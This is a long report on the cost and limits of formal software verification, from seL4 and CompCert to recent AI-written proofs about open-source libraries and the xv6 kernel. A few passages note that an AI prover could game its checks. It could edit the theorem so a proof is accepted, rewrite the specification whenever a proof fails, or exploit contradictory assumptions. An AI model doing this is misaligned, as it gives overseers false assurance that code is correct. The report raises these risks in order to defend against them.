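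The handshake has about 1,200 lines, so the whole kernel is more than 30,000 times as large. Proving the handshake correct would show that AI-assisted proof can work on ordinary kernel code, but would give little evidence about whether it can handle the way thousands of such pieces share memory. Failure would be a stronger reason to doubt that all of Linux will be proved correct by the end of 2027, because the handshake is small and has a well-defined protocol to prove it against.

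## What earlier verified systems cost, and what their proofs left out

Long before AI systems could write proofs about software, a few teams wrote them by hand for programs of several thousand lines. The best documented of these programs are the seL4 kernel and the C compiler CompCert. Their records show how much labour each part of the work took and which bugs remained, so they are a good test of the worry that proofs about large programs are intractable.

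### seL4 and CompCert

A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps this privileged code short by running services such as device drivers as ordinary programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes its main theorem, which states that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways that an abstract specification allows, and therefore never crashes. The team finished this proof in 2009 and then built others on it. One shows that programs cannot change data they have no authority over. Another shows that the kernel can stop information leaking between partitions if the operator configures it correctly. A third shows that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The team still had to assume that the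 hardware, boot code, cache management and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

CompCert's theorem is about the programs it compiles. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, says a program "goes wrong" if it does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into machine code C, and S does not go wrong. Then, for every behaviour B,

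S ⇓ B implies C ⇓ B.

Here "S ⇓ B" means that the program S runs with behaviour B, which covers the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. The compiler may refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that even a compiler which refused every program would satisfy the theorem, so only ordinary testing can show that CompCert is useful.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | About 5,900 lines of Coq |
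| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 31,900 lines of Coq |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 27 | 5.4 |
| Effort | 2.2 person-years to build, 20.5 to prove | About 3 person-years in all |

The seL4 line counts come from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4. The CompCert figures are 14% and 76% of Leroy's total of 42,000 lines. The other 10% define the languages involved.

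seL4 needed about five times as much proof per line. One likely reason is that Leroy wrote his compiler in the programming language inside Coq (now Rocq), so he could reason about its functions directly, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C code that manipulates memory. Leroy also found ways around some hard proofs. To decide which values should occupy the processor's few fast registers, CompCert runs an unverified routine, and a small verified checker then confirms that no two values needed at the same time share a register. AI-assisted proof relies on the same division between untrusted search and trusted checking.

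Both projects produced programs fast enough to use. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, code compiled by CompCert ran on average 12% slower than code compiled by gcc at a common optimisation level. Both projects have also grown. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) put CompCert at 50,000 lines and 4 person-years of work. Its developers say it now handles almost all of the 2011 C standard on four families of processor. By 2014, seL4's proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines.

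### From thousands of lines to millions

Linux has more than 40 million lines, over 5,000 times as many as the verified part of seL4. gcc and clang each have millions of lines, hundreds of times as many as CompCert, though counts vary with whether they include tests and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take about 6 person-years if a team repeated their work with the tools already built. At that rate, a proof of Linux would take some 32,000 person-years, and at seL4's ratio of proof to code, it would have more than a billion lines.

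These estimates for Linux could be wrong in either direction. Irving's forecast covers only memory safety, a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, and should need less proof per line. On the other hand, the seL4 team designed its kernel to be provable. It handles most requests from start to finish without interruption, and the verified version ran on a single processor core, whereas Linux does many things at once on many cores.

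The effort of verification may also grow faster than the size of the program. In the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation the kernel performs. Every operation has to be checked against every invariant, so 100 operations and 100 invariants require 10,000 checks, and doubling both numbers requires 40,000. Most of these checks are easy and better suited to a machine than a person, but their number still matters for a program as large as Linux.

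Some earlier attempts failed. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix, and after 5 person-years it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. A later German project, Verisoft-XT, set out to verify Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V. Klein and colleagues report that the project abandoned the proof and instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor. Hyper-V is the closer precedent for Irving's plan, because it was a commercial product and the verifiers had not designed it for proof. Both attempts came before AI provers, which do the part of the work that the UCLA team struggled with.

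### Verified software in use

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 under attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles around verified components. One of them was an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4, with Linux inside one partition. DARPA gave hired hackers control of the Linux partition, and they could neither break out of it nor disrupt the flight.

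Nobody had verified that copy of Linux, but the engineers had confined it to a partition, so an attacker who captured it gained access only to what the partition could reach. Confinement takes far less work than proving Linux itself correct, and it works well when designers can separate the critical functions from the rest. It protects a web server less, if the server's valuable data and network connections are all inside the same copy of Linux. Only one team tested the system in the trial, and for a limited time.

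Amazon Web Services began by checking designs instead of code. From 2011, its engineers described some of their most complicated systems in TLA+, a specification language, and ran a model checker on the descriptions. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found a fault that could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the fault, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

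Checking a design doesn't show whether programmers have followed it. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes this point about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Raft has a formal specification, but the specification covers only part of what a working product needs, and programmers still have to turn it into code. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but independent research on verified code has found bugs in similar places.

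### Where the bugs were

Proof found far more faults in seL4's C code than early use did. Before the team began the main work of verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. In one case, a piece of hardware signalled "no interrupt waiting" with the value 255, but one line of the kernel checked for zero instead. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half of which fixed errors in the algorithms or the design.

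Researchers have to test verified software independently to find the bugs its proof missed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in gcc and 202 in LLVM, the framework that clang belongs to. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced incorrect code without warning.

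CompCert was among them, but its bugs were in parts the proof did not cover. Six were in the unverified front end, which translates the text of a program into the form the verified part accepts. One of these caused the compiler to treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison. Two other bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time and found no errors in the middle of the compiler, where optimisations happen. They had found bugs in that part of all the other compilers. Leroy's team responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of that code.

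The programs Csmith generated had no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so it could not test how compilers handled them. An unverified compiler can also improve until Csmith has great difficulty finding bugs in it. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a fault. But LLVM's developers had spent many years fixing bugs that Csmith found, whereas Csmith found none in the verified part of CompCert even at the outset.

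Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that spread data or computation over several machines: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the protocol implementations, where such errors are common in unverified systems of the same kind.

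Most of the shim bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the operating system. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a client's whole message, so it failed when only part had arrived. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose data. A third bug appeared in code generated from a verified program. The function was logically correct, but it called itself so many times that it ran out of memory, which the proof had assumed was unlimited.

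The specification bugs are more worrying for large AI-written proofs, because the checker did not detect them. IronFleet's code ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not regard it as an error, though it would probably matter to a bank's customers, whose payments could go through twice.

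In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that comparing verified with unverified systems is unfair. Methods should be compared when given the same resources, since a team could have spent years of proof effort on more testing instead. Neither bug study made that comparison. They show that proofs removed bugs from the parts they covered, but not that proof was the most efficient way to remove them. If AI makes proofs take little effort, the objection becomes much weaker.

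Both studies also suggest where to focus testing. In the distributed systems, the faulty connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for it that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs.

### Programs that nobody can specify

Mike Dodds, of the verification company Galois, distinguishes difficult projects from merely expensive ones. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a verified gcc within a year. Dodds thinks warehouses full of mathematicians could do it for less than the roughly $2.2 billion that a series of superhero films cost. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody could start, because nobody can define a web browser mathematically.

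Dodds thinks a good specification is mathematically clean and easy to reason about. It describes a system with a clear boundary, the system's designers and users agree on it, and it stays much the same when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels can have specifications like this, and they are where formal verification has succeeded. He calls them "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". For most other software, developers have user manuals, slide decks, tests and stories about what a user might want. With old software, people may treat whatever the program already does as the specification.

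This is a serious obstacle to verifying software in general, but a smaller one to Irving's plan. A compiler is one of Dodds's own examples, and any program, including a browser, can be memory-safe. His confidence about gcc may even be too high, because someone would first have to resolve the conflict between its two treatments of pointers, which is difficult as well as expensive.

### Changing code, scarce experts and reluctant buyers

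Dodds wants specifications to be stable partly because software changes all the time, and a change can break a proof even if the new code is correct. Klein and colleagues recorded how much work several changes to seL4 required.

| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
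| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About a person-year |

The last change was small but took a lot of work because it violated assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel. Some of those assumptions were false for the new code, so the team had to find others and prove those everywhere. Nobody had to fix bugs in the verified code, which is otherwise a common kind of change.

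Linux developers publish a new release roughly every two months, each with thousands of changes, so a proof that took a year to repair would always describe an old kernel. Galois and Amazon avoided this problem on a smaller scale when they verified parts of s2n, a library for encrypted connections. They set up the proofs to run again automatically whenever somebody changed the code, and most changes needed no manual work on the proof. But the functions were small, and their specifications rarely changed.

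Proofs of this kind also require rare skills, and respondents to the earlier survey of users named this as an obstacle. One experienced engineer, working part-time, took seven months to verify a single major optimisation in seL4, and few others could have taken over if that person had left.

Few buyers have thought verified software worth the price. Dodds says nobody has verified gcc because the benefit would not justify the cost. Klein and colleagues are more encouraging about small, critical systems. They calculated that seL4 cost $362 per line, including the research, and that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line. By an industry rule of thumb, software certified to a demanding security standard costs about $1,000 per line and comes with weaker assurance. Klein and colleagues estimated that verified software would still cost about twice as much as ordinary software. Most companies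 sell ordinary software, and their customers cannot easily see that a verified product is better.

### The costs that cheap proofs leave

seL4's accounts show how far free proofs would have reduced the bill. Of the 20.5 person-years, 11 went into the proofs themselves and 9 into tools, libraries and the general framework for reasoning about C. The two specifications took only half a person-year. An AI system that wrote all the proofs at no cost would therefore have cut the bill by just over half. On a second kernel, with the framework already in place, it would have removed nearly all of it.

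The half person-year understates the work of specifying the kernel, because the team also spent 2 person-years on a working prototype, which a tool automatically translated into one of the specifications. Much of the thinking about what the kernel should do went into that prototype. The team then found hundreds of mistakes in the specifications while working on the proof. An AI prover can discover that a program doesn't match its specification, but somebody still has to decide which of them is wrong.

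Fast automated proof search should also solve much of the maintenance problem, because a machine can redo overnight a proof that would take a person months. But it does not show whether a change to the program should also change the specification. If the AI rewrites the specification whenever a proof fails, the project will always have a valid proof, but eventually the specification it proves will no longer describe what the program should do.

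Proof search helps least with the models of hardware, operating systems and languages. A checker could not have found the missing limit in CompCert's model of the PowerPC, because the theorem was true of the processor the model described. Somebody had to run compiled programs or read the processor's manual to find it. Engineers can also verify the connecting code, and IronFleet's record suggests that this helps, but however far they extend the proof, it still relies on a model of something they have not verified.

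Cheaper proofs lower the price of verified software but don't make its benefit easier for buyers to see. Klein and colleagues thought in 2014 that halving the cost again would make verified software competitive everywhere, at least for programs of seL4's size. AI provers may well achieve that reduction. Companies would still have to pay people to write specifications for their products, and Dodds gives good reasons to think that many companies could not do so.

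### An objection from 1979

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs could never give the confidence that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians believe a theorem, they said, because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes errors. Proofs about programs, they argued, are too long and dull for anyone to read, so they never get this scrutiny. They imagined a programmer who leaves a verification system running for hours and returns to find thousands of lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason to trust that result.

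They were right that nobody would want to read the proofs. Trustworthy Systems says seL4's proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. But a reader does not have to follow a machine-checked proof to trust it. Leroy cites the mathematician Thomas Hales, who argues that proofs checked by a suitable proof assistant are orders of magnitude more trustworthy than even carefully hand-checked ones. Reviewers can then concentrate the social process on the checker, which is small and is tested by thousands of unrelated proofs.

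The bug studies support this reply. Tests using six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's optimisations, and that result did not depend on anyone reading the whole proof. Lipton's own blog reported it in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), forty years after the objection.

The objection is still strong for specifications. People have to read them, argue about them and use them before anyone can be confident that they describe what was wanted, and outsiders found every known bug in CompCert's and IronFleet's specifications. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also warned that the specification of a real program would be almost as long and complicated as the program. That wasn't true of seL4 and isn't true of memory safety, but it may be true of the browser that Dodds's aliens wanted.

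### Jane Street changes its mind

For many years, Jane Street, a trading firm that writes most of its own software, considered formal verification too expensive. In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, Minsky (2026) writes that he had told people for 25 years that the company was not interested, except in special cases such as hardware design. His example was the seL4 kernel, which by his figures took 25 person-years, with about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. That total includes designing and building the kernel and developing new tools, so a second project would have taken less work. He thought this effort could be worthwhile for a security-critical kernel with a fairly clear specification, but not for Jane Street's software, even the most critical.

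Jane Street is now hiring a team to work on formal methods, because AI has made proofs both easier to produce and more valuable. Models make proofs less work and let more people use the tools. Meanwhile, agents write code faster than people can check it, and that code tends to be overcomplicated and full of odd bugs. Minsky adds that agents work better with feedback, which a failed proof provides. The company has already seen this with types. If the type system rules out a class of errors, an agent cannot introduce one that the tests miss.

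Jane Street's decision is good evidence about cost, because the company had long resisted and is spending its own money. It is weaker evidence about results, since the announcement is also a job advertisement and the team is only now forming. Jane Street is also an unusual customer, in that it controls its own version of the programming language OCaml and its programmers complain when new type-system features arrive too slowly. Minsky is cautious about the provers, since in the company's experience models still need human help with complex proofs. A programmer often knows why a program works, and the model mainly turns that explanation into a form the proof assistant will accept.

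## What AI systems have proved about real code

In October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the verification company Theorem reported that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that other programs use for jobs such as unpacking files and decoding images. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 900 times as many lines as the hand-written proof of seL4.

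### From tests to theorems

The team took its specifications from existing tests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running programs on enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has a harness, a short piece of code that passes a block of bytes to the library, for example as a picture to decode. Claude turned the harnesses into theorems. Each theorem rules out a crash on every input of up to 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer tries only some of them. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

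Because the harnesses already existed, Claude had less freedom to choose an easy theorem. The theorems are still weak. For example, an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy one of them. The theorems also cover only the code that a harness reaches, and РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* counts 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, about two per library.

Claude wrote the proofs about compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. With this approach, the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct, and nobody has to rewrite a library in a language that makes proofs easier. But each theorem applies to only one compiled program. Most servers and phones use other processors, and compiling a library for them could introduce a fault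 that the RISC-V version lacks.

If some input can crash a library, the theorem about it is false and can't be proved. Failed proof attempts therefore led Claude to bugs, and OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. РБК-Украина lists several others, including a counter in a decompression routine that could drop below zero, which might make the program write outside its memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory, and fuzzers seldom try inputs that large. After fixing a bug, Claude proved the theorem for the corrected program, so users benefit from that proof only if the library's maintainers adopt the fix.

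The team also tried two stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard version. CPython has no official mathematical definition, so the proof could have been valid for a specification that didn't match CPython's actual behaviour. The team therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET says the differences, in roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases.

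Rocq checked the proofs, but they rely on a machine model that covers only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running in a simulated Linux environment. A web browser runs many threads and loads libraries while running, so the theorem does not cover a bug that depends on the timing of two threads. The news reports all rely on Anthropic's own account, and an outside review of the 239 specifications would add more confidence than running the checker again. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make such work much cheaper, which suggests that cost still limits who could repeat it.

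### How the search works

AI provers work in a loop. The model proposes a proof, the checker rejects it with an error message, and the model uses the message to try again. A small example shows the steps. Suppose a function reverses a list, and the task is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original. Write x · L for the list L with the entry x added at the front, and L · x for the same list with x added at the end. The function leaves an empty list alone, and otherwise follows the rule

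reverse(x · L) = reverse(L) · x.

The model first tries induction. It proves the claim for the empty list, then assumes that the claim holds for L and tries to prove it for x · L. The checker accepts the first part but stops at the second, and the error message contains the goal that remains:

reverse(reverse(L) · x) = x · L.

The model may assume that reverse(reverse(L)) = L, but it cannot use this yet, because the x is in the way. It therefore proposes a lemma, a smaller theorem that it will prove separately, for any list M:

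reverse(M · x) = x · reverse(M).

Another induction proves the lemma. Applying the lemma with M = reverse(L) turns the remaining goal into x · reverse(reverse(L)) = x · L, which follows from the assumption.

Sometimes no lemma can help, because the property is false. In the binary search that Bloch corrected, low + high could overflow a 32-bit integer, so a model asked to prove that it never does would have to change the program. The model could also get a proof accepted by changing the theorem, so a careful team keeps the theorem in a file that the model cannot edit.

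Researchers built this loop before models could get far with it. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google. Baldur wrote a whole proof for Isabelle at once, and when Isabelle found an error, the system gave the faulty proof and the error back to the model. Baldur and an older tool, Thor, together proved nearly 66% of the test theorems.

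The loop works better with a proof assistant than with an automated verifier such as Dafny, because a proof assistant shows exactly which goal remains. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent years on formal methods before turning to fuzzing, explains that a failed attempt with a constraint solver gives little hint of what to change. Solvers are also unstable, so even renaming a variable can make a working proof fail.

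Large proofs need a way to organise their lemmas. An Anthropic researcher's first attempt to have several copies of Claude work on Fermat's Last Theorem stalled because the agents lost track of the project, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. The researcher then used a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, so many agents could work without overwriting one another. Claude finished the proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and says Claude worked "largely autonomously". The agents had a detailed human proof to follow, which people who verify software seldom have.

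If there is no such plan, a person usually has to provide one. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

### A whole kernel, on a small scale

The result closest to Irving's plan comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processor cores at once, lets hardware interrupt it, and has a file system that must survive a power failure. Zeldovich also worked on the experiment with the 123 libraries, so the two groups overlap.

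The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world", apart from a few listed errors, such as a message that a program failed to start. The theorem rules out any memory error or fault in how cores share data that could change the output, even though neither appears in its statement, for the same reason that the thermostat's temperature limit ruled out code injection. It covers the kernel and a handful of small programs, including the one that reads the user's commands. For other commands it allows any output, though a separate theorem guarantees that no program can corrupt the kernel.

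This proof addresses some doubts left by the work on seL4 and Hyper-V. xv6 was not designed for verification, and its code changed little apart from fixes for 11 bugs, some of which could crash the kernel. The proof covers the boot code and the assembly code, which the seL4 team had to assume correct. It also covers the compiled program, so gcc does not have to be trusted. However, xv6 is short and clear enough for students to read, and Kaashoek helped write it.

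| Proof | Who wrote it | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 200,000 | 20.5 person-years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem, in algebra | People | 150,000 | 6 years |
| xv6 kernel | Claude, directed by two researchers | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, largely autonomously | 13 million | 11 days |

The Feit–Thompson figures come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Line counts exaggerate the progress somewhat, since the xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, compared with 23 to 27 for seL4, depending on how one counts the kernel's code. Part of the difference comes from the xv6 proof's more detailed hardware model, in which the steps within a single instruction can interleave with other cores' work. Labour is a better measure of progress. If only the two authors worked on xv6, they spent at most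 about seven person-months on it, including the time to build a new framework for such proofs.

During those months, Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper, which is itself long. They mostly supplied knowledge of how to divide a kernel proof into parts, which few people have.

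The xv6 theorem also doesn't show that the system ever responds, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. And it doesn't show that one program's secrets can't leak to another. The seL4 team did prove this for suitable configurations, and an AI company would need it to keep a model's weights secret from other software on the same machine.

### Scores on short tasks

Single projects show what is possible, but teams seldom publish the attempts they abandoned, so benchmarks are a better measure of how often models succeed. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked models to write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it, a task they call vericoding. They collected 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the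 Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Dafny score is higher partly because a solver fills in many steps that a Lean user has to write out.

VERINA, by Ye and colleagues (2025), has only 189 tasks, all in Lean, but it grades code, specification and proof separately. The best model wrote correct code for well over half the tasks and an adequate specification for about half. With one attempt per task, it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs.

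These scores are too old to describe current models. Bursuc and colleagues found that on an earlier set of Dafny problems, where the model only has to complete the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Both benchmarks also came out before the models of late 2025, which in Donaldson's experience were much better at formal proof than earlier ones. He had never used Lean, but with one of those models he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof.

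Even a perfect benchmark score would be weak evidence that a model could verify a kernel. A benchmark gives credit for each task, but a kernel theorem is not proved until every part is. If a kernel had 5,000 functions and a model could verify 96% of them, the theorem would still be unproved, and the remaining 200 functions would probably be the hardest. Benchmark tasks are also mostly self-contained. Someone writing a sorting function does not have to know what any other function does, but kernel functions share memory, and each must preserve facts that the others depend on.

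In practice, Donaldson says, a small lemma deep in a proof may turn out to need an extra assumption, which the team then has to carry through every theorem that depends on it. As a result, he says, people working on a large proof never know how close they are to finishing. He also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. Size also causes problems for solvers. Engineers who maintain a verified access-control system at Amazon Web Services reported that proofs broke more easily as the code grew, until the breakages delayed releases.

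An AI prover may be able to handle these difficulties because it can repair thousands of theorems overnight. The xv6 proof is better evidence of this than any benchmark, because xv6's functions share memory.

### Theorems that are true and useless

A checker also accepts proofs of useless theorems. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a verified sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order, meaning that for any two positions i < j, the entry at i is no greater than the entry at j. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of this, because an empty list has no two entries that could be out of order.

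If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input still allows a list of zeros. If every entry must also come from the input, the function can repeat the smallest one, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification is adequate only when it also requires each value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. A programmer would notice the problem with the empty list at once, but a similar gap is much harder to see in a specification of several thousand lines.

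A proof can also tell us nothing about a program because its assumptions contradict one another. For example, a team might assume that the program's memory allocator never returns the same address twice, while also representing addresses as 64-bit numbers. There are only 2⁶⁴ such numbers, so 2⁶⁴ + 1 requests must produce a repeat. From this contradiction a prover can derive anything, including that the program is correct. Tests would not expose the problem, since no real program makes that many requests, but an AI system searching for a proof could find the contradiction and use it.

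Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, including any that a model has added. The list leaves out assumptions written into the theorem itself, as in "if the allocator never repeats an address, then the program is safe", so somebody has to read the theorem to find them. The Ethereum Foundation therefore counts the theorem statements and their hypotheses among the things that users still have to trust in a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.

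Some projects already let AI write the parts that a checker cannot check. *evm.asm*, an experimental Lean project for programs that run on RISC-V, warns users that its description of the processor's instructions is "vibe-generated" and that nobody has compared it with the official one. Its proofs may be valid and still not apply to any real processor. The warning is clear, but a user who saw only the word "verified" would miss it.

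### Checking the specification

The most direct defence is for a person to read the theorem. When the company Succinct had Claude formalise a cryptographic protocol, reviewers had about a thousand lines of Lean to check by hand, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. They had Claude build a document that placed each Lean statement beside its English version, and found this much easier to review than every argument in the original paper. But a reviewer can confirm only that two statements match. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, Lean protocol and running code for FlashProve, a cryptographic prototype, all agree.

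Teams can narrow such gaps with further proofs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about part of the Monad blockchain. At first the proof covered only a mathematical model of the rules, but the team later proved that the C++ function in use was equivalent to the model. Writing the model also exposed a design error before anyone had written the code.

Another defence is to avoid writing a new specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents a tool that takes a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The AI system supplies the translation and its proof but cannot change the theorem. This approach suits translation, optimisation and other changes that should preserve a program's behaviour. It cannot show that the original program was correct, and a faithful translation reproduces any bugs in the original.

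Teams can test a specification much as they test a program. For the sorting function, they would check that the specification accepts [1, 2, 3] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2] and rejects [], [1, 1, 1] and [3, 2, 1]. They can also introduce a bug into the program and see whether the proof still passes, which is how Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification. They can rule out contradictory assumptions by proving that at least one example satisfies all of them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in a simulator and confirmed that it printed "hello world", which shows that their theorem is not true merely because the system prints nothing. The test is weaker evidence that their hardware model is consistent, because the simulator is a different program from the model.

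Fuzzing remains useful after a proof because it also runs code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found two bugs outside the proof's coverage. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

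Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code of older programs containing 21 known logic bugs, places where the code broke a rule it was supposed to follow. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof, in ordinary prose, that the code was correct, and looked for the point where the argument failed. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules for itself, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so the rule also hinted at where to look. Still, it suggests that current models reason well about a property the code should have once they are told it, but often fail to think of it themselves.

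### How far the results are from Irving's targets

None of these results comes close to a proof about the whole of Linux, gcc or clang. If Linux compiled to about 1.3 machine instructions per line of source code, as xv6 does, its 40 million lines would produce about 52 million instructions. At the library experiment's rate of 33 lines of proof per instruction, a proof of memory safety would need roughly 1.7 billion lines, ten times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. At the rate of the xv6 proof, it would need nearly 10 billion.

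A tenfold increase in a year sounds achievable if proofs grow in proportion to code, but the evidence that Donaldson cites suggests that they don't. The lower figure also comes from separate single-threaded programs, and threads are much of what makes a kernel hard to verify. In Irving's favour, no working copy of Linux contains all 40 million lines, because each build leaves out drivers for hardware the machine lacks.

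The xv6 kernel, whose proof does deal with many cores, is about 6,000 times smaller than Linux, a gap of twelve and a half doublings. To cover all of Linux by the end of 2027, the largest verified kernel would have to double in size about every five weeks. For a stripped-down configuration of, say, a million lines, it would have to double every two months. That pace would be extraordinary, though spending far more on computing could produce a sudden jump, since only two people directed the xv6 project. On this evidence, Irving's Linux forecast looks very unlikely if read strictly and only difficult if read leniently. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, and even that limit is 30 times the size of xv6.

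Small parts of the real kernel are easier to verify. Claude's proof about zlib covers one, and Galois's WireGuard project with RAND would add another. AI systems are also finding faults in parts that matter more to security. Help Net Security reports that a further round of tests in the bug-finding experiment found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run inside the kernel. A proof of memory safety for Linux would have to include that verifier, because a program it wrongly accepts could write anywhere in the kernel's memory.

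There has been less progress on verifying gcc and clang, and the recent proofs have made that goal less urgent. The library and xv6 proofs are both about compiled programs, so a compiler error could not have gone undetected. If proofs about machine code become easy to produce, operators of critical systems will not have to wait for a verified compiler. However, they would need a new proof each time they recompiled, whereas one proof about gcc would cover every program compiled with it.

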